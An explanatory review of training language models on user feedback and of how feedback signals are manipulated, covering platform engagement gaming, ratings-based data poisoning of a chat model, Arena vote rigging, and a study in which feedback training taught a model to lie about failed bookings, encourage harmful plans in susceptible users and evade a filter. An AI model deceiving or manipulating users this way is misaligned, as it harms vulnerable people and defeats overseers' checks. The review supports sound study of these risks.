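Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions written by researchers. On WildBench, which contains longer and more detailed requests from real users, it gave the worst scores of any training data and left Vicuna worse than before training. LMSYS data produced the same pattern on WildBench. Training Vicuna with the KTO method to favor praised replies over criticized ones also lowered its WildBench score.

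Unclear requests probably explain much of this. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Developers train the model to give the rewritten, vegan recipe in response to the original request, which didn't mention being vegan. The model learns to guess at unstated wishes. This may help when a request is vague, but it can hurt when the user has already specified everything, as many WildBench users have. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

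Their comparison of the rewrites is consistent with this. A reward model scored the reply written with the user's complaint higher than one written without it 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% when it was given just the original request.

#### Are the judges at fault?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful but automated judges fail to notice this. They planted errors in good answers, such as leaving a crucial condition out of a database command, and asked models to improve the answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 43% to 78%. In a smaller test, telling Qwen3-8B only that something was wrong raised its success rate by about ten percentage points.

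When they repeated the experiment with 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. In cases where only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong AI judge picked that reply 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judges seemed to favor changes in style over corrections.

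This weakens the evidence from Liu and colleagues' reward model but doesn't settle the question. For the real complaints, another model judged whether the reply had addressed the complaint, which favors a reply written with the complaint in view. Those judgments also agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though agreement was good for the planted errors. The experiment also tested revisions rather than training. Finally, judge bias alone can't easily explain why Liu and colleagues' judge gave complaint-based training higher scores on one benchmark and lower scores on the other.

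The two teams also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed complaints that applied only to the person making them, which left 48%. Liu and colleagues did not filter these out, so they probably trained on many requests like the vegan recipe.

#### Sorting corrections from personal wishes

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, build this distinction into training. Their system splits each message into parts and asks how each part relates to the original request. For the wedding toast, it might do the following:

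- **"Cut it to two minutes"** is a correction, because every good answer to the original request had to meet that limit. The model should change its default behavior.
- **"Mention that they met in a choir"** is a refinement, because a toast without the choir could also have been a good answer. The model should add such details only where they fit.
- **"What should I give them as a present?"** contains nothing to learn about the toast.

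One small add-on to the model learns from the corrections. Another learns to decide, from a request and a draft reply, whether the draft still needs refinement. The system also avoids training on rewritten replies, because a model that fixes one wrong fact may also change the tone and structure, and training would reinforce changes nobody asked for.

### Learning without a rewrite

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both the rewrite and the classifier. They let the model reread its own reply with the user's next message in view, and calculate for each word:

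score = log(probability of the word, given the next message ÷ probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an extra word from 30% to 3%, that word gets a score of −2.3, and training makes it less likely. When the next message is unrelated, such as "What is 27\*4?" after a draft email, the scores stay near zero, so the model learns almost nothing from that message.

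Training on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised it only to 50.7% and slightly lowered the model's score in math and coding.

This method can still turn one user's request into a lasting change in the model's behavior. A request to make an email more formal lowers the scores of words such as "Hey," so the model will write work emails more formally in future. That is useful if the model serves only this user. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a similar aim for personal agents, which are trained on repeated requests and corrections while people use them.

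### Whose judgments are missing or misleading?

Satisfied users mostly say nothing or move on to their next request. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates whether users like a reply from whether they react to it, much as TikTok's survey models separate users' opinions from their chance of answering. If 60% of users like a comforting reply and 5% of those say thanks, it gets thanks 3% of the time. If 90% like a spreadsheet formula but only 1% of those say thanks, it gets thanks 0.9% of the time. A model trained on thanks alone would score the comforting reply higher, even though fewer users liked it.

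Researchers treat silence and ambiguous replies differently. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) treats silence, sarcasm and thanks for effort as unclear and doesn't count them as verdicts. Peng and colleagues count some neutral messages as positive if the user praised a nearby reply on the same topic. They also treat a relevant follow-up question as a good sign, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues might label the same question a request for clarification and count it as negative.

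Some dissatisfied users leave without complaining. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), people described restarting the conversation or trying another assistant. Several inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback. About a third of conversations with Google's coding assistant contained only one message from the user, so they had no reaction to analyze. *UXBench* looks for new messages that arrive too soon for the user to have read the whole reply, which can be a sign of trouble even when the user doesn't complain.

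Praise can also reward the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the LMSYS data, these requests were also of lower quality, partly because some users tried to get around a model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. In WildChat, they were of higher quality than average, so a developer can't assume that praise means the same thing in every product.

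Users sometimes complain about justified refusals too. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 replies labeled from users' reactions, and it performed about as well as conventional ones overall. Before training, they corrected 572 of the labels, about 0.3%, because users had objected to a justified refusal. When they trained a smaller version without those corrections, its score for preferring justified refusals fell from 90% to 29%, while its score for preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72% to 97%.

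The models that process the feedback add their own preferences. In WildFeedback, GPT-4 interprets the complaint, writes the better reply and judges the result. When Shi and colleagues didn't show it the user's stated preferences, GPT-4 often favored the replies models give by default. Jin and colleagues used reward models to filter out poor rewrites. Training improved results on WildChat users by 23.4 points with the filter and only 2.5 without it. But the filter can also remove rewrites that meet unusual wishes if the reward model scores them low, so the remaining data reflects both the users and the filter.

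Using data from more people may reduce some of these problems. Peng's team and Jin's team each trained better models on data from many users than on the same amount of data from a few.

### Do users know they are giving feedback?

Unlike someone who knowingly rates a reply by pressing thumbs-down, a user who types "shorter" may only want a shorter answer. WildChat's users had at least agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. Liu and colleagues warn that training on such conversations can leak private information. A complaint like "she wouldn't like that" is often harmless by itself, but a model can't interpret it without the earlier messages about, for example, the user's sister.

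Jin and colleagues' method needs still more data, because it builds a profile from a user's past conversations. They leave privacy-preserving personalization to future work. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance wherever companies learn from interactions. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know that models learn from what they write.

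## How easily can each signal be manipulated?

Once people know that a system learns from feedback, some will give feedback to steer it. A creator can buy clicks, and a political group can report its opponents' posts. The company that runs the system can also influence survey results through the questions it asks. The system itself may distort the signal if training rewards it for changing how people rate instead of serving them better.

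### Creators buy engagement or beg for it

Behavioral signals are the easiest for outsiders to fake, because anyone can click at any time. Cunningham (2023) notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that one of the best predictors of whether someone will engage with an item is how often other people have. This makes fake clicks worth buying. Suppose a platform has shown a new video 1,000 times and 50 people have clicked on it. If the creator pays for clicks from 100 fake accounts, the click rate rises from 5% to almost 14%. The same 100 clicks would hardly change the rate for a video that the platform has shown a million times.

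Platforms can consider who engages with an item as well as how many people do. Facebook has used a "broad trust" score, which measures how varied an item's audience is, and a "click gap" score, which is based on how much traffic a website attracts on its own. A hundred fake accounts with similar habits would probably do little to improve either score.

Engagement bait is harder to stop because the people who respond are real. These posts ask for likes, comments or shares for their own sake, as in "Comment YES if you love your mother." Cunningham reports that Facebook demotes engagement bait, copied posts, links to pages full of ads, and titles that withhold or exaggerate information. These get high engagement but disappoint users, and in most cases Facebook's experiments confirmed that demoting them increased long-term retention.

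Creators can exploit the algorithm without understanding it. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the US, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of its most popular US pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. The people running them mainly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Readers may learn to distrust tempting headlines, but this only partly helps. In a simple model by Cunningham, honest publishers run their most tempting true headlines, while dishonest ones can invent anything. A false story is worth nothing to the reader, who can't tell in advance which stories are false. If one type of false headline got more clicks than the rest, dishonest publishers would switch to it until readers became suspicious. The model therefore settles at a point where all the headlines that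 dishonest publishers use get the same click rate. This requires:

share of headlines that are true = t / s

Here s is how much the story would be worth to the reader if it were true, and t is the value of s below which nobody bothers to lie. When s is twice t, half the headlines are false, and when s is four times t, three quarters are. Headlines at these two values of s get the same click rate, so a platform can't use clicks to find out which group is more often false.

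### Groups coordinate their reports and ratings

A small group can greatly affect volunteered ratings because few other people give them. If a product has 20 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, ten fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4. Negative controls have the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found Twitter users reported or dismissed tweets to help themselves or a cause.

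Some platforms cap the effect of such signals. If reports after the 20th don't lower a post's score any further, a group that files 200 reports achieves no more than one that files 20. But the cap also means that 200 honest reports about a scam count as only 20.

Platforms have also explored trust scores for users. A platform might weight each person's reports by how often moderators upheld that person's earlier ones. If moderators upheld 5% of a group's earlier reports, 100 new ones would count as five. The scores can also help a platform identify people who coordinate their reports, and decide whether a report should demote a post immediately or send it to a human reviewer. LinkedIn uses reports to decide what its reviewers check first, which limits the harm a false report can do on its own.

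### Why surveys are harder to target

A survey makes this kind of attack harder because the attacker can't choose when to be asked. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* that inviting only a subset of users largely eliminates the danger of coordinated attacks, because an attack would succeed only if the platform invited many of the attackers. The platform can also exclude suspicious accounts before inviting anyone.

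Suppose attackers control 1,000 of a platform's million accounts and always respond when they can:

| | Attackers' answers | Other answers | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating button that 1% of other users press | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Survey of 10,000 random users, all of whom answer | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Same survey, but only 2% of other users answer | 10 | 200 | 5% |

Random sampling reduces the attackers' influence by a factor of about 90, but a low response rate brings their share back to more than half its original level. Inverse propensity weighting could help if the platform knew that the attackers always answer. Each of their answers would then count once and each ordinary answer 50 times, which would return their share to 0.1%. The platform would find new accounts harder to recognize because they have no survey history.

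An attacker targeting a single video can keep watching it until the survey appears. Kuaishou shows its survey on about one view in 200, so 1,000 fake views would produce about five surveys. That is much less efficient than faking clicks. But ordinary viewers give fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, so five fake answers could outnumber all the genuine ones about a small creator's video. A model that predicts survey answers limits the damage because it learns from answers about many videos.

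Ordinary users might also misreport their opinions to influence the ranking. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand tested this by asking 984 Americans how much they trusted 30 news sites. The researchers told half of the participants that Facebook would receive the overall results and that the goal was to show more people content from trusted sites. This made the ratings slightly more polarized by party, but participants still trusted mainstream sites much more than sites that published false or highly partisan stories. The result is reassuring about individuals, but the participants came from a paid survey panel, so the study did not test what an organized campaign could do.

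Creators can also influence a survey-based ranking without answering any surveys, because platforms rank most videos by predicted answers. Facebook's model for Reels estimates a viewer's interest partly from predicted likes and shares. Suppose 70% of people who like a video say it matches their interests. If creators learn this and beg for likes, the share might fall to 50%, but the model's predictions would still reflect the old 70% until it had learned from new surveys. Creators can exploit the timing of surveys as well. Kuaishou's question can appear after seven seconds, so a strong opening could earn a good answer for a video that gets worse later.

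An attacker may be able to steer a feed gradually toward particular content by planting posts that the targeted users like. *The Like Trap* (2026) simulated this with AI agents as users and a feed that recommends posts similar to those a user has liked. In the first 100 rounds, the agents liked many of the planted posts from the early stages, and posts from the final stage appeared mainly after that. People may be less willing than AI agents to like whatever they see.

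### A few hundred ratings can change a chat model

Attackers can also use thumbs ratings to teach a chat model something false. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who, like any other user, can only write prompts and rate the replies. They trained an open seven-billion-parameter model on 200 hostile ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones.

On multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that endorsed a false claim about an imaginary animal rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the attack. For false financial news it rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that ran only such tests wouldn't notice the problem.

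Adding more ordinary ratings gave little protection. With 100 hostile ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings don't cancel out the hostile ones because the hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other things.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It repeated the false facts in only 16% of answers even when half of the 10,000 ratings were hostile. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions to a coding task after training on 200 hostile ratings. The model could already write such code, so training only had to make it more likely. Most of the experiments used KTO, which trains on single ratings. The effects were smaller with direct preference optimization,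 at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers.

These results depend on a company training directly on raw ratings, including those from an attacker's unusual conversations. Commercial models are much larger, and companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. Meta trained its reward model for hearts on 100,000 of them, so 200 hostile ones would be 0.2%, compared with 1% in the dilution test. Hillel and colleagues recommend auditing and cleaning feedback before training on it. A simple start would be to limit how many ratings are used from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200 ratings.

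### Votes on public rankings can be rigged

Arena's voters don't see which models they are comparing, but models have recognizable styles. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written a reply. An attacker who can do this can vote for a chosen model every time it appears.

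Researchers have estimated the effect by adding rigged votes to copies of Arena's past data, without touching the live ranking:

| Study | Votes in the data | Rigged votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating* | 1.7 million | 3,127 | Moved one model from fifth place to first |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | Raised models by about ten places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Just over 100,000 | Under 2,000 | Raised many models by two or three places |

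The first attack required 206,000 conversations because the chosen model appeared in only about one in 66. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can use the other conversations too, because Arena estimates all the scores together and a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. In some cases a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

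*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to influence the ranking without dishonest votes. A voter can favor a model by choosing the subjects or languages it handles best and then voting honestly, which raised some models by up to 15 places. Submitting extra copies of other models could also raise the target by up to 15 places, and the two tactics together could raise it by up to 45. In these tests, an attacker could add up to 10,000 comparisons with chosen prompts, about 10% of the original data, and submit up to ten copies of another model.

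Rankings with more votes are harder to rig, but the number of rigged votes needed grows only in proportion to the total. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so a gain that requires rigged votes equal to 2% of the total would take about 100,000. Models with few votes are easier to move, just as new videos are easier to promote with fake clicks.

#### Defenses

*Exploring and Mitigating* treats defense as a way of raising the attacker's costs:

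cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of identifying the model

Without defenses, an attacker's main expense would be identifying the model, at about $440. If a site allowed 100 conversations per account, the 206,000 conversations above would require 2,060 accounts. Login requirements and bot-detection tests increase the cost of each account and each action, respectively. Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and it worked with the researchers to add more defenses. As of January 2025, it knew of no attempts to rig its ranking.

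Filtering out suspicious votes helps less. When Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted the models' past win rates, rigging still raised the target model by six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. An attacker can also avoid detection by casting some normal votes.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving different groups of prompts equal weight, so that a large number of questions in one language can't dominate. They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. The formula reduced the largest gain from submitting extra copies from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Blocking many similar submissions would be simpler.

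### The company chooses the question

A company can influence a survey without faking any answers. Cunningham argues that platforms often want to show less offensive or inflammatory content but don't want to appear to be judging it. In 2020, Facebook told engineers on News Feed to avoid words such as "trust," "quality" and "authority" and to talk only about user preferences.

Survey answers are useful for this purpose if users object to the same posts as the platform, but often they don't. According to Cunningham, platforms have been disappointed to find that users are fairly positive about content the platforms consider sensitive. Platforms therefore try several wordings, compare the answers with their internal measures, and may end up with an awkward question such as "Is this good for the world?"

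Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document confirming that the question was meant to "support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences." This fits former Facebook employees' claim that the company chose the question because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation, but it doesn't show how Facebook chose the wording.

If the claim is true, users still answered honestly, and the question may have improved the feed. But Facebook would have chosen the question because the answers matched its misinformation measures, so it couldn't treat that match as independent evidence that users object to misinformation.

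A company can also raise its survey scores by choosing when to ask and what scale to use. It will get higher scores if it asks only people who kept watching than if it also asks people who left. On YouTube's scale, which has four positive options out of five, 80% of answers would be positive even if people chose at random, so a company could use such a scale to advertise high satisfaction.

Companies also influence behavior through default settings. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides like counts. When people had to turn the setting on, 0.72% did so. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. The share of users who appear to want like counts hidden therefore depends heavily on the default.

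Outsiders can check some of a company's claims by running their own surveys. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California has replicated many of the platforms' findings about users' negative experiences. A company could make its surveys more credible by publishing the exact wording, who received each question, and which alternatives it tried.

### Training can reward a model for changing the rater

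A chat model trained on ratings can earn more approval by giving better answers, but also by misleading users or influencing what they do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, an open model, using KTO and thumbs ratings from simulated users, who were themselves language models. There were four kinds of conversation:

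- **Booking.** A tool for booking travel failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** The user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, the simulated user enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Therapy.** The user wanted to do something harmful, such as relapse into drug use, and rated encouragement highly. The model learned to encourage it.
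- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

The therapy and politics results are extreme forms of the sycophancy seen in GPT-4o, since the model told users what they already wanted to hear. In the other two tests, the model went beyond sycophancy. It misled the user about what had happened in the booking test, and in the advice test it changed what the user did, which changed how they felt when they rated it.

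#### A small group is enough

Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so in the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible, with background details suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It could do this without being explicitly told that a user was gullible.

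Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate harmful encouragement +1 and careful advice −1, while everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone careful advice earns an average rating of 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving everyone else careful advice earns 1. That is only 0.04 better than giving everyone careful advice, but training can still produce this behavior if the conversation contains a clue about who is susceptible.

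Such behavior is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, there is a 13% chance that a random sample of 100 conversations includes none of them. Average ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, since both groups are happy. In standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

Paid annotators are harder to target individually than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, while it has the user's current conversation and perhaps a memory of earlier ones.

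#### Did the safeguards work?

Williams and colleagues first mixed in data from conventional safety training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

They then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to recognize. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

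#### How much do simulated users show?

The experiment shows what training does if some people rate this way, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. The models were also small by current standards, although a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 developed similar problems. Testing the method on real people with drug problems would be unethical.

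Some related evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that found training on human feedback could teach models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. Claude users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which the model may have confirmed false beliefs, though this doesn't show that training on those ratings would make the problem worse.

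*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested the effects of manipulation in public policy, finance and health on participants in the US, the UK and India. It measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how people's beliefs and decisions changed. This can help a company find out whether a finished model manipulates people, which is a different question from whether training on thumbs ratings would teach a model to single out the most susceptible users.

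### Comparing the signals

Random sampling offers no protection against the trained system, because it influences everyone who might later receive a survey. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above and in earlier sections:

| | Outsiders and creators | The company | The trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item surveys | Hard to target, but easier when few people answer or creators learn what predicts a good answer | Easy to influence through wording, timing and scale | Possible if the system can mislead people before they answer |
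| Volunteered ratings | Easy for organized groups, unless the platform limits each account's influence | Fairly easy to influence through button design and reminders to rate | Demonstrated with simulated users, including when only 2% were susceptible |
| Behavior | Clicks are easy to fake; months of normal-looking use cost more | Easy to influence through defaults and layout | Possible if the system builds habits or attachment that look like satisfaction |
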